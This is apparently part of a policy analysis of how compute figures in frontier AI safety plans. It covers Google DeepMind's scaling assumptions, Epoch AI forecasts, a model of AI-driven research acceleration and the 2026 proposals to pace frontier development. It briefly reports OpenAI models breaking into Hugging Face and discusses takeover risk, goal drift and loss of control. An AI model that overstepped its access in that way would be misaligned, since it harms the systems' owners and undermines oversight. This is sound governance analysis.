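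| Assumption | Where compute comes into the argument | What Google DeepMind concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Compute, data and better algorithms drove past progress and can keep growing | Build defences that fit today's training methods |
| There is no human ceiling | Capability has risen with compute, and nothing suggests that it will stop at human level | Use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones |
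| Timelines are uncertain | Many forecasts compare computing power with the human brain, and their dates differ by decades | Prefer defences that developers can install at short notice |
| Progress may accelerate | AI researchers might improve AI quickly even on a fixed stock of chips | Use AI to speed up safety research too |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Capabilities don't leap ahead when compute and research effort grow gradually | Prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave remoter risks for later |

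In all five, compute is an input to a forecast.

### Ten thousand times GPT-4

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, the same rate that Anthropic forecast in 2023. Mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that training compute will keep growing at this fourfold rate until 2030. They rely on a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. The study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, looked for physical limits that might prevent this growth.

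Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. If training compute grows fourfold each year, that increase takes about 6.6 years (log 10,000 ÷ log 4). GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a run of this size would be expected in late 2029.

| Possible limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
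|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | As much computing power as 20 to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | Each training step takes a minimum time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

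Epoch AI expects power to run short first. If a network of sites got only the lowest amount of power in the table, the largest training run would be ten times smaller than the headline figure. At fourfold growth a year, even this pessimistic case would only delay a run of the headline size by about twenty months.

Shah and colleagues also see no clear reason for algorithms to stop improving at their recent rate, with the compute needed for a given result halving about every eight months. Over 6.6 years, this would double effective compute ten times, adding another factor of 1,000. Effective compute would then reach ten million times GPT-4's.

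Epoch AI put the cost of all this at hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues reply that the reward for automating work is enormous, because wages make up more than half of the world's economic output. They consider technical limits and the willingness to invest, but not whether governments might stop the growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned later in 2025, lists "tight regulation" among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from the trend.

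### The trend in 2026

The forecast has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would shorten the 6.6 years to 5.7. The largest run listed in its summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, which works out to almost exactly fourfold growth a year.

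Grok 4 dates from July 2025, however, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early that year. If nobody has trained a larger model, growth in training compute has slowed sharply, but more probably somebody has and hasn't published the figure. A rule requiring developers to report their largest training runs would show which is true and give Google DeepMind better evidence for its assumption.

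The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is still too small for the 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% efficiency, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months. Reaching the 2030 figure in that time would take fourteen such sites, or fewer if the developer used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster on the same chips.

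According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This seems to contradict its figure of fivefold growth. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

Both growth rates can be right because chip sales and the largest training run are different quantities. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips. If the installed stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, with no change in how long a run lasts, the run's share of the chips doubles every year and reaches 80% after five years. Soon after that, the largest run cannot grow faster than the supply of chips.

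Developers have put off that moment by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounted for roughly a third of the increase in scale since 2018. But it thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches nine months around 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from a base that may already be a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

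This affects what a government could achieve by restricting the supply of chips. If it halved the world's stock today, a training run that needed 2.5% of the chips would need 5% of those left, and a rich developer could still get them. Other users would run short first. Once the leading companies hold most of the chips, the same restriction would slow their largest runs almost directly. A limit on the size of runs would work at either time if inspectors could enforce it.

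### Warning measured in compute

Shah and colleagues plan for the next few increases in scale, not for every system that anyone might ever build. This is safe only if capabilities don't leap far beyond what developers have prepared for. They therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase.

Suppose one model completes 20% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and the next, trained with four times the compute, completes 35%. The developer can expect scores to keep rising with more compute, and can strengthen its monitoring before a model reaches 90%. If scores could jump from 5% to 95% from one model to the next, the developer would need to have every defence ready in advance, however unlikely the danger seemed.

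Google DeepMind also relies on continuity to defer work on some risks. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns at run time, so that its safety training no longer applies. In early 2025 Shah and colleagues thought run-time reasoning was still too weak for this, and they asked developers to keep watching for it. They also deferred work on AI systems that edit their own weights and on new dangers from superintelligence. They expect to see such risks coming while there is still time to work on them.

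The evidence for continuity is stronger for broad tests than for narrow ones. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who found that when compute increases tenfold, it predicts average scores on large sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points. A forecast of 60% could therefore mean anything from 40% to 80%, but this margin rules out a jump from near-zero to near-perfect average scores. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance-level accuracy to more than 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test designed to mislead language models.

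In both cases, training compute had risen about tenfold or more from one model to the next. A developer that had trained a model in between might have anticipated the ability. Continuity therefore gives useful warning only if developers increase compute in small steps and test the model after each one. A rule could require this, for example by forbidding any developer to train a model with more than three times the compute of the largest one it had already tested. Shah and colleagues don't propose such a rule, although it would be a modest form of compute governance and would directly protect an assumption on which much of their plan depends.

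Such a rule would miss some unexpected gains in capability. For example, users might discover a prompting method that makes a released model much more capable without any new training. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing" because many people would gain the new ability at once, before anyone had tested it.

The assumption also concerns inputs rather than dates. Shah and colleagues write that they "do not rely on any restriction on the rate of progress" in calendar time. A tenfold increase in compute takes twenty months if compute grows fourfold a year, but would take less than eight if it grew fortyfold a year, leaving less time for any warning.

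Google DeepMind proposes to respond to faster AI progress by speeding up safety research as well. If AI systems do most of the work on both capabilities and safety, a month might produce as much safety research as a year does now. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up the two kinds of research at similar rates in the near future because they share many tasks. It says it is hard to predict which will gain more in the longer term, and leaves that question to later work.

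This lets the plan do without a limit on compute, but it makes the plan rely heavily on one uncertain forecast. Some of the work also can't speed up much. Even if AI research went ten times faster, legislatures would still need time to debate, and power station operators would still have to shut down equipment to repair it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people will have to make decisions in what is, for humans, a short time. If safety research fell behind, developers could wait for it, but the plan has no rule for when they should.

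### When AI systems do the research

The acceleration that makes this so pressing would come from AI systems improving AI. Economists disagree about how likely it is. Some expect AI to add less than one percentage point to American growth over ten years, while others think that it could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Shah and colleagues use a simple model to show that very rapid growth is at least plausible:

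(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so the left-hand side is its rate of growth. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. With β = 0.6, each further percentage gain becomes about 1.5 times as hard whenever A doubles.

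Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation and multiplying both sides by A gives:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

How efficiency grows depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is 1, γ is also 1 and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time and growth is hyperbolic, which means that A becomes infinite on a definite date in the equation. In reality some other limit would intervene first, but perhaps only after enormous progress.

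Shah and colleagues take their estimates of r from Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose best data were for computer chess. The estimate for chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the true value could easily be above 1. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but again the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with both slowing progress and an explosion, which is enough for Google DeepMind's purpose of preparing for either.

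The model's two main weaknesses both concern compute. It assumes that progress depends only on thinking, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments, so the predicted growth is too fast. It also holds the stock of chips fixed even though companies keep buying more, which makes the predicted growth too slow.

### The effect of less compute

The same equation can show what would happen if the researchers had fewer chips, a question that Shah and colleagues don't ask. Rearranging it gives the time T needed to raise efficiency from A₀ to any chosen level A₁:

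T = c^(−λ) · (1/θ) · ∫ A^(−γ) dA, taken from A₀ to A₁

The integral depends on the start, the target and γ, but not on compute, so T is proportional to c^(−λ). As an illustration, if λ is 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth makes the time 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as long. The factor would be about 2 with λ = 0.3 and about 6.3 with λ = 0.8.

Suppose that with all its chips a company would need six months for the first doubling of efficiency. The time for ten doublings, an improvement of about 1,000-fold, would then be:

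| Ratio r (with λ = 0.5) | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings with full compute | Ten doublings with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 7% longer | 7 years | 22 years |
| 1.2 | 6% shorter | 3.9 years | 12 years |

In the second row, the eight extra years could determine whether there is any time for safety research. But the slowdown is proportionally smaller than the cut. A government would have to remove 99% of the compute to make progress ten times slower. The cut also leaves r unchanged, so hyperbolic growth would stay hyperbolic and reach the same point later.

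The calculation doesn't support a cap on the size of training runs, because c in the equation is the compute that runs AI researchers, which such a cap leaves untouched. A company that obeyed the cap could still fill its data centres with AI researchers looking for better algorithms. That use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. The cap would stop the company from applying its discoveries in a very large run, but better algorithms would let it do more with a run of permitted size. To slow this kind of progress, a government would have to restrict the total number of chips or what companies do with them.

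The restriction also has to last. If a government cut compute to a tenth once and then let it grow fourfold a year again, the stock would recover in twenty months, and with λ = 0.5 the research would never fall more than twenty months behind.

If AI researchers and their experiments share the same chips, a tenfold cut in compute reduces both tenfold. The delay is still 3.2-fold with experiments included, as long as research effort falls in proportion. Including experiments does affect the growth itself. It makes an explosion less likely, because more efficient software produces more researchers without producing as many extra experiments.

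### Safety buffers

Shah and colleagues include safety buffers among their practical defences. A buffer gives a developer time to prepare its protections before a model becomes dangerous. Developers measure it in effective compute, as in the sixfold margin of Anthropic's first scaling policy, or in months.

Compute serves here as a trigger for safety measures. It is a sensible unit for deciding when to test, since capabilities track compute more closely than calendar time, but protections take time to build. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at the rate given above, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, and a sixfold buffer lasts nine months. If AI researchers doubled the pace of progress, it would last four and a half months. A six-month buffer would keep the time fixed, but the increase in effective compute it has to cover would rise from 3.4-fold today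 to elevenfold at double the pace, so the early warning would have to come from a much weaker model.

A limit on the growth of compute would make either kind of buffer last longer, but it wouldn't help with improvements that need hardly any compute. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised a model's score on a cybersecurity test up to twentyfold, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. A developer that measured its buffer only in training compute would have missed the change.

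### Encrypted processing

A company can protect model weights from thieves who have already broken into its servers by keeping the weights encrypted even while the model is running. Some chips contain a hardware enclave, a sealed area with its own built-in encryption keys, and data is decrypted only inside it. A remote user can also check that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected program before sending it data.

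The chip itself is the safeguard here, so compute plays none of the four roles set out at the start. Google DeepMind wants enclaves to keep outsiders away from its models. But an inspector also needs the remote check, because it could show which program a chip is running without revealing the weights. With some further work, the same hardware could serve the verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

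Shah and colleagues think enclaves are easiest to introduce for running finished models. Using them for training would require bigger changes to a company's systems and make errors harder to find and fix. Inspectors who want to verify training runs therefore need enclaves where companies have least reason to install them. A company worried about theft might still install them for training, in which case some of the equipment needed for a future agreement would already be in place.

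### Centralised development

Google DeepMind's defences against misuse also assume that dangerous capabilities will first arise in frontier models built by centralised developers, an assumption Shah and colleagues state outside their list of five. A developer can then block access to those capabilities with refusals, monitoring and security. Shah and colleagues note that this might fail if somebody assembled a dangerous system from several parts, each easy to reproduce. Protecting one part would achieve nothing, because an attacker could rebuild it without the protection.

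The passage doesn't mention compute, but frontier development is centralised in large part because compute is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By this measure, the assumption has become safer.

Access to finished models is spreading, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight model can download it and remove its safeguards. A closed developer that blocks access to a new cyber capability therefore keeps it from attackers for about half a year.

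Compute governance could help keep the assumption true by controlling who can train a frontier model. It would also have to cover the release of weights, since a licensed developer could still publish its model. Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. If they keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in four and a half years. Many more organisations could then train it, and outsiders would find them harder to count. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

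### A slowdown on purpose

Shah and colleagues don't discuss how a limit on compute would affect their plan, but they do consider what would happen if progress slowed by itself, for instance if more compute stopped producing better models under the current paradigm. They say their approach would then "fail relatively gracefully". Much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it was meant to prevent.

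The same reasoning would apply if governments stopped anyone from training a model above a certain size. The most dangerous systems would arrive later or not at all, and developers would have longer to finish their defences. The plan would lose little of its value, because developers are meant to install its defences whenever they become necessary. A defence that is ready in 2030 will still work if the system it was meant for arrives in 2035, provided that developers still build AI in the same way.

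A limit on compute could make it less likely that AI development stays within the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues consider a different paradigm much worse for their plan than a stall in progress, since they would have to reconsider the whole approach. They also note that rising costs give companies a reason to look for cheaper ways to build AI. A strict cap on compute would have the same effect, because researchers who can't use more chips will look for methods that don't need them. Such a method might not suit Google DeepMind's defences or an inspection system based on counting chips.

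The danger that researchers will switch to other methods is greater with a severe cut in compute than with a limit on its growth. Companies have invested heavily in chips and in people who know how to use them. If a rule let companies keep using those chips, most researchers would have good reason to stay with methods that Google DeepMind knows how to make safer.

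## The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI development

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he didn't want to pause AI development and that pausing was "just not possible". John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had asked him whether the bigger danger was that bad regulation would slow AI and deprive people of its benefits (Cheeky Pint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*, podcast interview, 6 August). Amodei said that foreign adversaries would keep building AI and that investors with many trillions of dollars opposed even slight restraint. He did accept safety measures that slowed AI a little, and suggested that economic growth of 9% a year instead of 10% would be acceptable as insurance against the risks.

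*A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an online post of this exchange, argues that Amodei's comments conflict with *Core views*, in which Anthropic had allowed for a halt to AI progress if safety proved too hard. A company that plans to warn of danger needs someone to be able to act on the warning, and Amodei seemed to rule that out. Over the next sixteen months he changed his mind about slowing AI, but not about stopping it.

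### Tests at home, chip controls abroad

By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding regulation. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly.

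Outside testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It uses training compute to help determine which models it covers, but does not restrict compute itself.

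Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. He credits American export controls with much of the United States' lead in AI and wants governments to tighten them. This is the kind of compute governance that Sastry and colleagues call allocation. But it limits China's access to chips, and nothing in the June proposals would slow an American company whose models passed the proposed tests.

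Amodei expected that governments might soon need stronger measures, once the best systems resembled "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need to buy time, but competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling when developers build systems above a given level of capability.

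| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% |
| Google | 191 | 2% |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated |
| Others | 18 | Not estimated |

The counts come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which copied the list on the first day. The total was 1,134 then and later rose to 1,386. The staff shares, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, are based on LinkedIn figures. Google's share assumes a staff of about 10,200, so it can't cover the whole company.

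Most employees didn't sign, but many of the people behind the technical safety agendas did. They include Leike and Sutskever, who announced OpenAI's Superalignment team; Shah, Irpan and Dragan, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper; and several of Anthropic's founders. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

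The statement doesn't mention compute, chips or data centres, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" played down the chance of extinction. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it allowed people who disagree about how great the danger is and when to act to sign the same statement.

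Because of that ambiguity, a government can't tell from the letter what to build. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes its own definition. Under that definition, the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers or improving safety. AI progress paced this way might still be much faster than it is today.

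IFP is also more cautious than the signatories about the evidence. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August. IFP therefore recommends 23 preparations that would be worth having even if the danger never arrives. Compute measures are prominent among them and include tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better records of where American chips are sold, monitoring of foreign computing by intelligence agencies, and a data centre in which outsiders could verify everything. IFP's list also gives prominence to verification tools, which were missing from Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions.

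### From asking to delaying

Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for pacing frontier AI because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

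He also explains why he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone in a sustained way or carry out a cyberattack, so safety researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. They can learn a great deal from current models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it also means the case for pacing depends on how researchers use the time.

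His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, much as OpenAI had suggested in 2023. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and left the other two to others.

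On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or government-licensed organisations would check the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training as well as release, which the June proposals had not included. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

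Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic also acted on its own, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from improving capabilities to work such as alignment. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic would wait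 longer if it wasn't satisfied in January.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

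The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI development, in which AI systems gradually take over AI research and speed it up. The forecasters run the simulation with and without a given policy and compare when capabilities arrive. Because they are very unsure about many of the inputs, they get a wide range of answers and report the middle one.

The result is so small because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better algorithms with help from the company's existing models. They lose six weeks of help from a somewhat better model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set them back about two and a half days (42 × 0.06). The run that starts in January can use whatever they discovered in November and December.

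This arithmetic is much cruder than the simulation, but it shows that the answer depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would have made research 30% faster, the loss would be nearly thirteen days. Lifland thinks the simulation's figure is slightly too low. That figure also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving a hundred experts to other work could slow Anthropic further.

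A waiting period does more because it applies again to every new model:

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

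Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They give the same explanation, that research continues with the last model the company was allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Neither delay is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

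Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how inadequate he considers the 14 days. He assumes that AI will go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

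The criticism is fair if the purpose is to slow the field. It is less fair to the pretraining delay, which Amodei justified mainly by security and alignment. A model can't be stolen before it exists, so six weeks of security work before training begins may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

### Rules about how companies use their chips

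About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for how the American government could bring about a serious slowdown.

| Option | Rule for developers | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models | All compute could have to go to running existing models for customers |
| Minimum shares | Spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on published safety research | 5% remains for making models more capable |
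| Older models only | Use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | No direct limit |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk, as outside assessors estimate it, below a maximum | No direct limit |

Unlike a cap on training runs, the minimum shares limit all the compute that goes into improving models, whether a developer uses it for one enormous run or thousands of small experiments. Developers also keep their chips and can still earn money from them.

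Safety research is hard to define because much of it also helps make models more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish nearly everything they do with the chips set aside for safety. A company that used those chips for capabilities would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies wouldn't test their real production code if they had to reveal it afterward. The group suggests starting with 5% of chips for safety and some exceptions, then raising the share if the published work is mostly about safety.

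A company could also cheat by running its own research through a friendly customer and buying back the data, so developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors working inside each company would check that they did.

The equation in Google DeepMind's paper gives a rough estimate of how much the shares would slow progress. If a company now spends 60% of its compute on improving models, the rule would leave 5%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%, so research compute would in effect fall to 10%, a sixth of its current level. With λ = 0.5, progress that would have taken two years would take nearly five (2 × √6).

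But the amount of compute in a given share grows with the company's total. If that total grew fourfold a year, a tenth of it would exceed the original 60% after about fifteen and a half months. The group wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, which would be essential if companies kept buying chips at that rate.

The group's ideal in its August proposals was the risk limit, because it would let a company go faster by being safer. The group gives an example in which racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and pacing could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That would allow each of three frontier companies a risk of roughly 1% a month, and their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. This is far more risk than American aviation rules allow, which is a one-in-a-billion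 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The risk limit also needs assessors who can quantify a danger that nobody has measured before, while the companies press them for a low estimate. By December, Lifland and his colleagues preferred to cap the compute spent on AI research. Amodei prefers to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safety measures. His rule targets the danger more directly, but somebody has to judge whether the safety measures are good enough, and that judgment is far more open to dispute than an auditor's check of the share of compute spent on research.

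### China, the law and the advantage of the leaders

If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones may overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would end the supply of both. Weak security also reduces the value of racing, because China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Amodei adds that export controls can hold China back while American companies slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

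These replies justify a slowdown of months, but not a long one. Even a year, the low end of the range Amodei hoped for in September, would use up the entire lead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. An agreement with China would need verification tools that researchers haven't finished yet, robust enough that a national government couldn't defeat them.

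Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break it, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A government order would avoid that problem. The AI Futures Project believes the United States could already require companies to pace themselves with very little preparation, though some of the project's proposals may need Congress to act, as might creating an agency with the power to compel audits. The government has shown that it can act quickly. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Supervising research inside a company is harder than stopping a sale, though, because the government must first know what the company is doing.

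Officials could abuse broad powers, so Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge themselves. Another advantage of compute shares is that they apply equally to every frontier company, so an official would find it hard to use them against one that had fallen out of favour.

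Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the firms already there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

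Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the worry about a moat, because its thresholds exempt small developers. A rule on compute shares could even help smaller companies, if it bound the leaders and left the others free to catch up. Among the leaders, it would preserve the existing order, since 5% of a million chips is ten times as much as 5% of a hundred thousand. Karpf's objection is stronger, and evaluators inside the companies only partly address it. They can report that a company has broken its promises, but the company still decides what to promise unless a government does.

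### What has entered the companies' own plans

Pacing has changed some of Anthropic's technical work. 爱范儿 reports that, besides moving staff, the company has begun testing how major new algorithms affect alignment and monitoring before using them to train models. Previously, safety researchers would often have encountered such an algorithm only in a finished model.

The pretraining delay is harder to classify. It has a purpose and a minimum length, but Anthropic hasn't said what its "higher standard" of alignment and security requires, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has met it. The pause rule that Anthropic gave up in February at least specified the capabilities that would trigger it. The 14-day wait is closer to a component of a safety plan, since it has a definite length and a clear starting point, and evaluators with employee-like access could check that Anthropic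 keeps to it. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time.

Google DeepMind's leading safety researchers signed the letter, but the company's current safety framework dates from April and doesn't address the pace of the field. OpenAI held back its reinforcement learning in August because of its models' behavior, before any rule on pacing existed.

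All the measures that would slow more than one company, including the 60- to 90-day wait, the power to block training and an agreement with China, remain requests to governments. The developers have also left out the part of the proposals that acts most directly on compute. Amodei wants to restrict the chips that China can buy, but Anthropic has not offered to limit the share of its own chips that it uses to make models more capable. If a competitor finishes an equally powerful model on the same day as Anthropic, the competitor can immediately use it to develop the next one, while Anthropic waits two weeks.

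## What the documents share, where they differ, and whether their reasons apply to compute

In these four documents, none of the three companies proposes limiting anyone's compute. They differ in how they otherwise consider compute and in what they expect from governments and other developers.

| Document | Role of compute | Relation to governance | Who should act | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
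| Anthropic, *Core views*, 2023 | Input to a forecast and, by implication, a resource for research | Contingency | "The world's institutions", once Anthropic has sounded the alarm | Not stated |
| OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023 | Resource for research | Parallel requirement, with a vague contingency in a footnote | Unspecified new institutions | Not stated |
| Anthropic, research directions, 2025 | None | Near silence | Governments, as partners in weapons-related tests | Not stated |
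| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Mainly an input to a forecast, and a trigger in safety buffers | External precondition | Every other frontier developer | Attackers switch to a less secure model, and one company's restraint may achieve little |

### Is governance an external precondition?

One could sum up all four by saying that the companies treat governance as something their plans need but other people must provide. One test of this summary is whether a reader can work out which part of a plan would fail if governments and competitors did nothing.

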